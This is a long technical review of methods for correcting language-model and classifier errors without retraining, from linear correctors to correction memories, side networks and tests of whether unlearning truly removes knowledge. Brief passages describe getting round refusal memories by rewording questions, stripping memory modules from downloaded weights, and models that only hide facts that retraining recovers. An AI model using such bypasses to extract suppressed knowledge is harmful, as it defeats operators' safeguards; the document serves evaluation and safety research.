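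Fisher rules did much better. With the data reduced to its first 50 principal components (the 50 directions of greatest variance), each rule removed its false alarm and kept all 114,000 true detections. The result was the same with 2,000 components.

The researchers then built single rules to remove 25 false alarms at once. This failed with 50 components, but always succeeded without any loss when they used more than 87. These tests show that the errors were separable from the recorded cases, but not how the rules would treat new pictures, because the researchers tested the rules on 114,000 pictures that they had also used to compute the covariance matrix.

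Three street videos provided new material. On one from Nottingham, with 2,896 true detections and 189 false alarms, a Fisher rule built from a single false alarm did no harm. Rules built from more false alarms lost more and more true detections. An SVM filter removed 13 false alarms without any loss. The other two videos came from public test sets, and the researchers trained a new SVM filter for each:

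| Video | False alarms before | After | True detections before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

The INRIA result is impressive. On the ETH video, the filter removed nine false alarms but also lost 118 pedestrians, which would be a terrible trade-off in a car. Each filter was made for its own video, so the zeros probably show that a linear rule can separate errors it has already seen, but are weak evidence about errors in a new video.

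### How many dimensions the data really have

The simple rule's result is evidence against the theorem's assumption, because the rule would have lost no pedestrians if the detector's states had filled a 4,096-dimensional ball evenly. Two standard tests suggested that only 13 or 45 of the principal components carried substantial information. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, stress that data can have fewer dimensions than the number of values describing each point. For example, points along a straight line are one-dimensional however many numbers describe each one.

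In 2018, Gorban and colleagues measured how separable 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people were. A network called FaceNet had turned each photo into 128 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 57 principal components. They compared how often one photo's rule fired on another photo with the rate for points spread evenly over a sphere. The photos were about as separable as points on a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions, or in 19 to 27 dimensions when they compared only photos of different people. In 16 dimensions, the theorem's guarantee for a billion points in a ball falls from 0.996 to about 0.36, even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$.

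Later theorems cover much wider classes of data than points spread evenly through a ball. One result from 2018 requires only that the new error's distribution doesn't put a large share of its probability in any very small region. The recorded states can lie anywhere in the ball and don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution, which is useful because the inputs to a deployed system change over time.

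This generality makes the guarantee much weaker. Let $C$ now stand for a constant, and suppose the error's probability density is at most $C/r^n$ times that of an even spread. If the rule fires on a recorded state only when that state scores at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the error's own score, it separates the error with a probability above $1-\delta$ from any set with fewer than

$$\frac{\delta\,(2r\alpha)^n}{C}$$

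points. Grechuk and colleagues work this out for $\alpha = 0.8$, $r = 0.75$, $C = 1$ and a probability of 99%. The rule can separate an error from about 828,000 points in 100 dimensions, but from only 91 in 50 dimensions, where the original theorem allowed a billion. They also proved bounds for log-concave distributions, a large family with a single peak that includes the normal distribution. For this family as a whole, the number of separable points grows only with the exponential of $\sqrt{n}$, and they show that this can't be improved much.

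All these theorems exclude data on a low-dimensional surface, because such a surface has no volume but holds all the probability. Hidden states in language models may come close to this case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) estimates that the states it examined lie near a surface with 8 to 12 dimensions, and that the information about whether an answer is correct occupies only 2 to 8. A layer's width is also a poor guide to the dimension of its data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the estimated dimension changed from layer to layer in language models whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers in every layer.

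A linear rule can still work on such data for a different reason, which is that right and wrong answers can have different average hidden states, as they did in *The Confidence Manifold*. Estimating those averages takes many labelled examples of both kinds, so the result supports general error detectors that learn from a long record, but not the claim that one error is enough to build a corrector.

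Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, points out that the earlier theorems separate points within one dataset and do not directly cover two different real datasets, such as errors and correct answers. Zhang proves that two classes with different averages and limited total variance become linearly separable as the number of dimensions grows, if the direction of the rule meets a further condition. This condition is important because, measured along a randomly chosen direction, a fixed distance between the averages shrinks as fast as each class narrows when dimensions are added. The proof also assumes that the numbers in a hidden state are independent of one another, which is rarely true in a trained network.

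### Catching an error's relatives

In the 50-dimensional example, the rule would fire on a new random state at most once in about 250 billion cases. That makes it safe but nearly useless, since it corrects the known error only if almost the same hidden state recurs. A stored list of bad inputs could do that without any geometry. A rule for Ruth Amsel should fire whether someone asks where she was born or asks for her birthplace, but not when the question is about another Amsel.

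Similar questions do tend to produce similar hidden states, so a rule can reach an error's relatives if its threshold is low enough. After whitening, the engineer can set the threshold at a fraction $\alpha$ of the error's own score. The face data show the effect of this choice. Gorban and colleagues treated each photo in turn as the error and checked whether its rule fired on any other photo:

| $\alpha$ | Rules that fired on another photo | Rules that fired on a different person |
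|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,058 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 751 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 123 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5 |

At the lowest threshold, 4,003 rules fired on other photos of the same person and on nobody else. This is the best evidence that a rule built from one example can generalise. At a threshold of 0.99, the rules fired on almost no other photos of the same person. Two pairs of identical photos appeared under different names, so most of the remaining mix-ups at that threshold were labelling errors.

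However, FaceNet had learned to place photos of the same person close together. Language models are not trained to group their errors by cause, so two questions that a model answers with the same wrong birthplace may produce hidden states that are far apart.

The pedestrian detector provides some evidence from real errors. On the Nottingham video, Fisher rules removed considerably more false alarms than they were trained on. Many of the extra false alarms may have been near copies of those used in training, because successive frames of a street often show the same lamp post or shop window.

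### What happens as corrections accumulate

An operator correcting many errors can build one rule for all of them or a separate rule for each. The surface of a single rule must be close enough to the centre to include every error. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, show that with $m$ unrelated errors, the surface's distance from the centre falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

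For example, suppose several errors lie at a distance of 0.8 from the centre of a 50-dimensional ball, in directions at right angles to one another. The limit on the cap's volume then gives the following figures:

| Errors covered by one rule | Distance of the surface from the centre | Largest possible share of ordinary states in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0000000004% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.003% |
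| 4 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 18% |

In 500 dimensions, the last figure would be 0.002%. This fits the pedestrian experiments, where one rule could remove 25 false alarms without loss only if it used enough components.

If the errors are related, their points lie in similar directions, and the surface can stay far from the centre however many errors there are. Gorban and Tyukin therefore sort errors into groups of similar ones and build one rule per group. The correct cases may also form clusters, such as one for each subject users ask about. For such data, Gorban and colleagues recommend first assigning a new input to a cluster and then applying the rules made for that cluster. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues proved separation theorems for clustered data and used groups of correctors to fix the errors of an image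 network on CIFAR-10.

Using separate rules keeps each cap small, but the rules' mistakes add up. If each of 100 rules wrongly rejects 0.1% of good answers, and no two reject the same ones, together they reject 10% of good answers. Two rules can also fire on the same input and give different replacements. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) acknowledges that correctors could conflict if a system makes too many mistakes.

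In a cascade, each corrector is added to the system formed by the model and all earlier correctors, which at least sets the order in which the rules act. An engineer can test a new rule on the whole system's outputs, including the cases that earlier rules already fixed. The geometry that makes such corrections possible can also let someone with access to a system change its response to a chosen input.

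### Teaching the corrections back to the model

Gorban and colleagues propose moving a cascade's corrections into the model's own weights once the cascade has grown long. They call this interiorisation. The model with all its correctors acts as the teacher, and a copy without correctors is the student. Both receive real and randomly generated inputs, and the student trains until its answers match the teacher's. If the student has enough capacity, it can then replace the whole cascade, and the operator starts a new list of corrections. The researchers expect this to restore the regular, high-dimensional spread of hidden states that new correctors depend on.

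This is a form of distillation, but the student starts from the model's existing weights. Gorban and colleagues expect it to be much simpler than the original training. But it reintroduces the repeated training and the risk to existing skills that correctors are supposed to avoid. Afterwards, the operator also can't undo a single correction by detaching its rule.

A narrow rule almost never fires on random inputs, so the teacher's answers to those inputs would be the same as the uncorrected model's, and the student would learn nothing about the correction. If the company wants its next model to stop outputting "Lisbon", it has to keep the questions about Ruth Amsel that triggered the error and include them in the student's training data.

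## Correction memories and side networks for language models

A linear rule can recognise a known error, but it doesn't contain a better answer. Recognising the error is enough for a pedestrian detector to drop a false alarm. But a language model that wrongly answers "Lisbon" has to answer "Oslo" instead, and its answers to related questions have to change too. A correction memory stores each correction separately and looks up the one that applies to the current question. A side network learns from thousands of corrections at once and adjusts every output. Both leave the main model's weights unchanged, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit them.

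### A memory with its own answering model

Most later correction memories resemble SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. Its memory holds corrections as plain text, for example "Where was Ruth Amsel born? Oslo". A scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that a stored correction $z_i$ applies to a new question $x$. If the highest of these probabilities reaches 0.5, a small language model $h$ reads that correction together with the question and writes the answer. Otherwise the frozen model $f$ answers as usual:

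$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_{i^*}$ is the correction with the highest probability. The faster version of the classifier turns the correction and the question into points and uses $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability, where $d$ is the distance between them. A correction therefore covers every question within a distance of 0.83. Engineers train the classifier beforehand on questions that do and don't fall under a given correction, so that the relevant questions end up within that distance.

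The small model is needed because the stored answer isn't always the right reply. If a user asks whether it is true that Ruth Amsel was born in Lisbon, the system should answer "false", not the stored answer, "Oslo". Mitchell and colleagues tested this with ten corrections at a time. On simple rewordings, SERAC was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a plain lookup that returned the stored answer. When the test also included true-or-false questions and implied facts, SERAC's accuracy was 91.3% and the lookup's was 51.5%. SERAC changed at most 2.8% of the answers to questions outside the corrections' scope.

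Most of its errors came from the classifier. The classifier recognised 85.5% of the harder questions that a correction covered, while the small model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the right correction. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly ignored only 70.6% of claims that resembled a correction but fell outside it. These claims can differ from the correction by a single number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000. When the classifier wrongly applies a correction, the small model usually gives a wrong answer because it knows little. It got only 4 to 12% of out-of-scope questions right.

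SERAC needs no access to the main model's weights or hidden states, so a company could attach it to a model it rents. The order of the corrections doesn't matter, since adding one only appends a few kilobytes of text. But Mitchell and colleagues tested at most 75 corrections at once, and they note that the memory could grow without limit. As a remedy, they suggest periodically distilling the whole system into a copy of the main model, which is essentially what Gorban and colleagues call interiorisation.

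### Stored keys and their radius

SERAC's classifier and small model both need a large set of example corrections for training. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, wanted a method that needs only the errors themselves, as they arrive. GRACE attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key $k_i$, which is the hidden state that entered the layer when the error occurred, a replacement value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. For a new hidden state $z$, GRACE finds the nearest key and computes the layer's output as

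$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert z - k_i\rVert < \epsilon_i\\ f_{\text{layer}}(z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The engineer finds the value $v_i$ by training it alone for 100 steps, until the rest of the model produces the right answer from it.

Everything then depends on the radius. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and Ruth Amsel has a brother, Karl, who was born in Bergen. The model already answers correctly about him. The engineer has stored a key for the first question below:

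| Question | Hidden state | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Ruth Amsel born? | (4, 3) | 0 |
| In which city was Ruth Amsel born? | (4, 3.4) | 0.4 |
| Where was Karl Amsel born? | (3, 4) | 1.41 |
| What is Ruth Amsel's birthplace? | (5.2, 3.9) | 1.5 |

A radius of 0.3 is too small, because the correction works only for the exact wording. At 1.6, the radius is too large, and the correction also makes the model output Oslo as Karl's birthplace. A radius of 1 avoids that error but does not cover the question about Ruth's birthplace, and no radius can cover that question without also covering the one about Karl's.

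GRACE changes the radii as new corrections come in, which can undo earlier corrections. Suppose every new key starts with a radius of 1, and a user reports that the birthplace question still gets "Lisbon". That question is close to Ruth's key and has the same answer, so GRACE enlarges the key's radius to 2 instead of adding an entry. Karl's question now gets "Oslo" too. When he complains, GRACE adds a separate key for his question, because it is close to Ruth's key but has a different answer, and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, about 0.71. The birthplace question is then outside the radius of Ruth's key, and the model answers "Lisbon" again.

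In the original tests this was a minor problem. After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model with 60 million parameters, GRACE scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, while the model's score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. The table needed 137 keys. In another test, GRACE edited GPT-2 XL to produce correct sentences in place of inaccurate ones from biographies GPT-3 had written. These 1,392 corrections took 1,341 keys, because nearly every sentence needed a different replacement. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that the corrections don't update facts they imply. If an engineer changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

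On newer and larger models, GRACE rarely applied its corrections to reworded questions. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested it on four models with 100 to 1,000 corrections, and it gave the new answer to 1 to 6% of reworded questions. They write that it answered the original wording correctly at least 99% of the time on every model, but their table shows 41 to 46% for one with 32 billion parameters.

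### Successors from 2025 and 2026

HoReN keeps GRACE's table but compares directions instead of distances. In the example, Ruth's key and the birthplace question point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Karl's question has a cosine of 0.96 with the key, so a threshold of 0.98 would accept the birthplace question and reject Karl's, which no radius could do. Fang and colleagues argue that a hidden state's length depends mostly on a question's wording, while its direction depends mostly on the subject. In a test with 1,000 corrections on Llama-3.1-8B, the switch from distances to directions by itself raised the success rate on rewordings from 7% to 33%.

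A second change raised it to 93%. Before comparing a question with the keys, HoReN moves the question's hidden state a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of all the keys, with far more weight on the most similar ones. A key whose cosine similarity to the question is 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at 0.5. This moves a reworded question towards its own correction but hardly moves an unrelated question towards any key, because the unrelated question is about equally far from all of them. Repeating the step would eventually pull every question towards some key, so HoReN does it only once.

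With 50,000 corrections from the zsRE test, HoReN still scored at least 89% on the corrected questions, on rewordings and on unrelated questions. But the unrelated questions in zsRE are easy to tell apart from the corrections. On WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share people and relations with the corrected facts, HoReN left only 63 to 68% of the answers unchanged. Karl's question is of this harder kind, and a company that corrects facts about real people will get many like it.

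LightEdit, from Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, is closer to SERAC. It stores corrections as text, retrieves the five most similar to the question and uses a trained classifier to discard those that don't apply. It has no small answering model. The frozen main model reads the remaining corrections in its prompt, and LightEdit lowers the score of the first token of the old answer. After 1,000 corrections to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

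| Test | Corrected questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| CounterFact | 99.7% | 81.4% | 97.8% |
| RIPE (related facts) | 98.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% |

Average performance on four general tests stayed at 61%. Without the classifier and the lowered score, the model still answered 90% of the corrected zsRE questions correctly, but only 46% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. As with SERAC, the hard part is deciding when a correction applies. Mitchell and colleagues also tried putting the correction in the main model's prompt, but in 2022 this worked for only 48.7% of simple rewordings. Newer models are much better at using text in their prompts, which probably makes SERAC's small model unnecessary today.

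Jung and colleagues also tested GRACE on zsRE, where it raised accuracy on the corrected questions only from 28.45% to 28.51%. Fang and colleagues had measured 99% or more on similar Llama models. The difference is too large to be chance and suggests that GRACE depends heavily on its settings. In both papers, GRACE barely helped with reworded versions of those questions.

Even plain retrieval does well at a realistic scale. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions about facts that had changed or appeared in Wikidata over five months. Its retrieval system stored every question with its answer and put the two most similar entries into the prompt. The system answered almost all of the stored questions correctly, and 79% of reworded versions. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within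 a few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate set of weights, had fallen back to the level of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Retrieval at most doubled the time per answer.

The retrieval system failed on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" The word "iPod" doesn't appear in that question, so a search for similar questions rarely finds the entry that lists Apple as the iPod's maker. The system retrieved both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models seldom combined them. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts also fell as the memory filled with newer ones.

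Other successors change what the memory stores. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each correction. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product the system adds to one of the model's weight matrices. The method then compresses each adapter as far as it can while the correction still passes a test. About 80% of corrections still worked after compression to rank one, the smallest possible, and the memory took up 5.2 times less space. The method remained effective with 50,000 corrections, but the main tests gave the system the right adapter for every question, so they measured storage but not how well the system chooses a correction, the step where SERAC and GRACE made most of their mistakes. *MEMOIR* (2025) puts all corrections into one added layer that switches off for irrelevant prompts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in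 Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies the combination of a memory and a scope check to questions about images.

### A side network that adjusts every answer

Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, did without a memory or a scope check. A small network reads the last hidden state $z$ of a frozen model and adds a correction to the raw scores $s$ of all possible next tokens:

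$$\hat s = s + \gamma\, W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{down}}\,z).$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the 1,536 numbers in the hidden state to 128. GELU is a standard nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ turns the 128 numbers into one adjustment for each of 262,144 tokens. The learned number $\gamma$ starts near zero, so the system at first behaves like the original model. If the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.6 and "Oslo" 0.01, the network has to raise the score of "Oslo" relative to "Lisbon" by more than about 4.1 to make "Oslo" more likely.

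The network has 34 million parameters, 0.73% as many as the text part of the frozen model, Gemma 4 E2B. Kishore trained it for about 25 minutes on a computer with an Apple M4 chip, using 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers. A penalty kept the adjusted probabilities close to the original ones. For comparison, Kishore trained a LoRA adapter with 6.6 million parameters on the same data. All three systems then took a 60-question exam on facts, arithmetic and reasoning, along with tests of general ability:

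| Test | Frozen model | With side network | With LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 7 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 125 of 200 | 125 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 144 of 200 | 144 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

Kishore describes the exam result as correcting 53.3% of the model's errors, but that figure is the system's accuracy (32 of 60). The frozen model got 53 questions wrong. The side network reduced that number by 25, or 47%, and the LoRA adapter reduced it by 43, or 81%.

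All 60 exam questions appeared word for word in the training data, as Kishore acknowledges. The exam therefore tests how well the network learned its training answers, and the network missed almost half of them. It scored 43% on a reworded version, which mostly added phrases like "Can you answer:" to the same questions. Neither exam tests whether the network can correct an error it was not trained on. For known questions with known answers, a correction memory would be the natural choice.

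The lack of damage to general ability is more interesting. Freezing the main model can't explain it, although Kishore argues that a frozen model has nothing to forget, because a module that acts on every token can still spoil any answer. The LoRA adapter also left the original weights frozen, yet it halved the MMLU score. In another experiment, Kishore inserted the side network at the seventh of the model's 35 layers and trained it on preferences between right and wrong answers. MMLU accuracy fell to 13% in a small test, although the main model was also frozen. The penalty for deviating from the original probabilities may have protected general ability, and Kishore describes no such penalty for the LoRA adapter.

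The paper doesn't settle this. The run with a weaker penalty also used a larger network and more training, so its lower exam score of 21 could have several causes. General ability was unharmed in that run as well. The paper reports the damage from LoRA as 30 to 75% in the abstract but 17 to 75 percentage points in the results.

### Corrections by users on their own phones

A user can correct an image classifier without any training. Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices*, built a food recogniser for phones that stores three typical feature vectors, called prototypes, for each kind of food. It labels a new picture with the class of the nearest prototype, and the pictures never leave the device. If the label is wrong, the user taps on the food and enters the right name, and the phone adds the picture's feature vector to the prototypes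 for that class.

On Food-101, a set of pictures of 101 dishes, the system was right 90.6% of the time before any corrections. The table shows what happened as users labelled more pictures:

| Labelled pictures per class | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | 0.018% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.179% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 0.870% |

With one labelled picture per class, the system would correct about 480 errors in 10,000 pictures and introduce about two new ones. These figures may be somewhat too favourable because, by the paper's definitions, the labelled pictures come from the same pool of errors that the researchers used to measure the improvement. Some of the corrected errors may therefore be pictures that the phone had just stored.

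The network that produces the feature vectors matters more than the update rule. Paramonov and colleagues trained their small network to imitate a much larger image model. When they instead trained the same network directly on food pictures, one labelled picture per class corrected only 0.6% of the errors. One labelled picture can correct errors on many others only if the network places similar pictures close together, as FaceNet does with photos of the same person. When storage runs out, the phone can drop its least recently used prototype, but an old error may then come back.

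### Forgetting by changing the input

An operator can use similar modules to make a model withhold information. The simplest way is to store a refusal as the "correction" for every question about Ruth Amsel. Another is to use a classifier to recognise questions about her and then alter the prompt, either by telling the model to answer as if it had never heard of her or by scrambling the part of the input that contains her name. This works less well for larger forget sets.

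In *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026), Chakrabarti and Baranwal do something similar with classifiers whose classes fall into larger groups, as dog breeds do. For each subclass, they first compute and store the average direction in which a small change to the input would most affect the model's loss. When someone asks the operator to forget one breed, the system uses the stored directions to calculate a single change for the whole group and adds it to incoming pictures of dogs where needed. This is meant to stop the model from recognising that breed while still letting it recognise the others. They prove that the method works under certain conditions. The operator doesn't need to retrain the model or keep a second copy of it.

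All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so they suppress knowledge without removing it. The module may also add to the information the operator holds. ERASE computes its stored directions from the training data, including the data it is supposed to forget, and a correction memory contains Ruth Amsel's name and her real birthplace in plain text.

A module also protects only against inputs it recognises. SERAC's classifier missed 14.5% of the harder questions that its corrections covered. If a refusal system missed each new wording with that probability, independently of the others, someone who tried ten wordings would have a 79% chance of getting an answer, and people looking for dangerous knowledge are likely to try more.

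Suppression is enough when the operator controls every request and the complaint is about what the model outputs. If Ruth Amsel only wants the model to stop telling strangers that she was born in Lisbon, a memory entry can do this within minutes, and the company can delete the entry if it turns out to be wrong. Suppression also works as a temporary fix until the next full training run. It is not enough if she wants the company to hold nothing about her, or if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the memory module.

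## Testing whether knowledge was removed or only hidden

Suppose the company fine-tunes its model until it no longer generates the statement that Ruth Amsel was born in Lisbon. Its engineers still don't know whether the weights have lost this association or the model has only stopped generating it. Researchers have several tests for telling these cases apart, and since 2024 they have also been checking the tests on models whose contents they know.

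### What each test can show

The most obvious test is to ask the model where Ruth Amsel was born. If it answers "Lisbon", unlearning has probably failed, but the model may also have guessed, or learned the answer from data that nobody asked to remove. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, trained models on data that contained close variants of each target example, then removed the target and kept the variants. Even retraining from scratch left some of the target's influence in the model. A correct answer is therefore evidence of failure only if a model that was never taught the fact would give it less often. A wrong answer shows even less, because the model might still answer correctly if the question were asked differently.

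Reworded questions are a harder test because fine-tuning may make an answer less likely only for the wordings in the forget set. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine small language models and produced 820 unlearned versions. Some versions came close to a retrained model on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, those versions' loss on the forgotten answers was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the answers, which corresponds to probabilities about 17 times as high.

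A linear probe can find an answer in a model's hidden states even if the model never writes it. If a probe trained on the hidden states for questions about other people can read Amsel's birthplace when the question is about her, the model still computes it. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up or in weights that the question doesn't activate. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although the right prompts can still elicit the knowledge.

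The logit lens shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. An engineer takes the hidden state at, say, layer 9 of 12 and applies the model's own output step to it. If "Lisbon" is probable at layer 9 and improbable at layer 12, the last layers are suppressing an answer the model had already computed. The logit lens needs no training, so it can't have learned the answer itself, as a probe might. It misses anything that the middle layers store in a different form from the final layer.

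In a relearning test, engineers briefly train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask about others. If they are testing for Amsel's birthplace, they can't include it in the training, because that would teach the model the fact again. The training may also make any model better at answering questions of that form, so an improvement counts as evidence only if it is larger than the same training produces in a model that was never taught the facts. Relearning can reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in any hidden state. If it reveals none, longer or different training might still do so.

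Engineers can also check how much probability the model assigns to "Lisbon" when it gives a different answer. This can reveal whether unlearning went too far or not far enough.

### The relearning results of 2024

Deeb and Roger started from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

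$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the right answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this number for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They split multiple-choice questions about unrelated facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, the four groups could not teach the model the answers in the fifth. Their recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

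One study applied gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

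The results were different for the birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. After the same retraining, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached a similar rate, up to 31.2%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does and is easier to reverse. They warn that tests on such facts make unlearning look more durable than it is.

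This is a serious problem because training a comparison model that was never taught the facts is practical only when researchers add those facts themselves, as they do in TOFU and the experiments by Kaleem and by Yang and Yeung. The best-controlled tests may therefore cover the knowledge that is easiest to remove.

Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the knowledge was only hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the upper half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. This showed that the test could detect hidden knowledge. The test might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, and it doesn't suit skills such as programming, which engineers can't divide into unrelated facts.

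### Checking the scores themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) similarly tested 12 common unlearning scores. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the facts about TOFU authors that were to be forgotten, some of them written as biographies or reworded answers. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good score should be higher for the models trained on the facts.

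They measured this with the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $A$ is the score of a randomly chosen model that knows the facts and $B$ the score of one that doesn't, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(A > B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A = B).$$

Suppose two models that know the facts score 5 and 3, and two models that lack this knowledge score 4 and 2. If we pair each model from the first group with each from the second, the model that knows the facts scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. A value near 0 means the score also separates the groups, but the models that know the facts score lower.

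Dorna and colleagues then took about 400 unlearned models and, for each score, kept those that were still useful and had passed it. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, which is a common way to save memory and adds no knowledge, and checked whether the score stayed the same. They also trained each model on the forget set and compared the change in its score with the change for a model that had never been taught that data. The table shows five of the 12 scores. The best possible value in every column is 1.

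| Score | AUROC | Stability after rounding | Stability after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which did best overall, measures how little of an answer a model needs to see to complete the rest word for word. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality depends, was the best at telling which models knew the facts. But the value of 0.43 means, roughly, that models that had passed this test regained the facts more than twice as fast as a never-taught model learned them. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data, and rounding alone often changed its result.

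The same paper shows why more forgetting isn't always better. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more forgetting, the never-taught model scored 0.31, SimNPO 0.32 and gradient difference 0.97. Gradient difference had forgotten far too much, which made its behavior on the forget set stand out, and its privacy score was 0.003. As Xu and colleagues note in their survey, stronger suppression alone need not mean better removal, and the way researchers combine scores can change which method ranks highest.

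### Models that hold, lack or hide the facts

Most of these scores depend on a model's outputs. Kaleem tested outputs and internal measurements together on models known to hold, lack or hide a set of facts, the birth cities of 48 invented people. The base models were GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 596 million parameters.

For each base model, Kaleem trained one copy on all the people, including the 48 facts, and three never-taught copies without those facts. Kaleem made the suppressed models by applying NPO to the copy trained on the facts while freezing its lower layers (the first 9 or 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and the first 21 or 27 of 28 in Qwen3). The frozen layers produce exactly the same hidden states as before, so the facts must still be there, however well the upper layers hide them. Another 48 people, who were not in any model's training data, served as controls.

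Models that have forgotten to different degrees are hard to compare, so Kaleem stopped each run at the first checkpoint that met three conditions. The model had to answer at most 15% of the questions it was meant to forget correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained people, and have a perplexity at most 20% above the original model's. Gradient difference never met all three conditions. RMU met them only on Qwen3, and two of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 needed a looser perplexity limit of 35%.

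Each test gave every forgotten person a score, and Kaleem used the AUROC to compare an unlearned model's 48 scores with those of a never-taught model. For the suppressed models, the results were:

| Test | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions as worded in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Reworded questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |

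The relearning test gave 0.65 to 0.80 across both models. To estimate how much of this could be chance, Kaleem compared the never-taught models with one another. On GPT-2 Small, these comparisons gave 0.44 to 0.56 on every test that Kaleem ran on all three models. By that standard, probes and the logit lens can distinguish a model that hides the facts from one that never learned them, but questions hardly can.

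The result for the original wordings was almost inevitable, because Kaleem selected the checkpoints for their low accuracy on those questions. The result for reworded questions is more informative, since the selection didn't use them. It also differs from Yang and Yeung's experiments, where rewording revealed leftover knowledge. One reason may be that Kaleem counted only right and wrong answers, while Yang and Yeung measured loss, which also changes when an answer becomes more probable without becoming the model's first choice.

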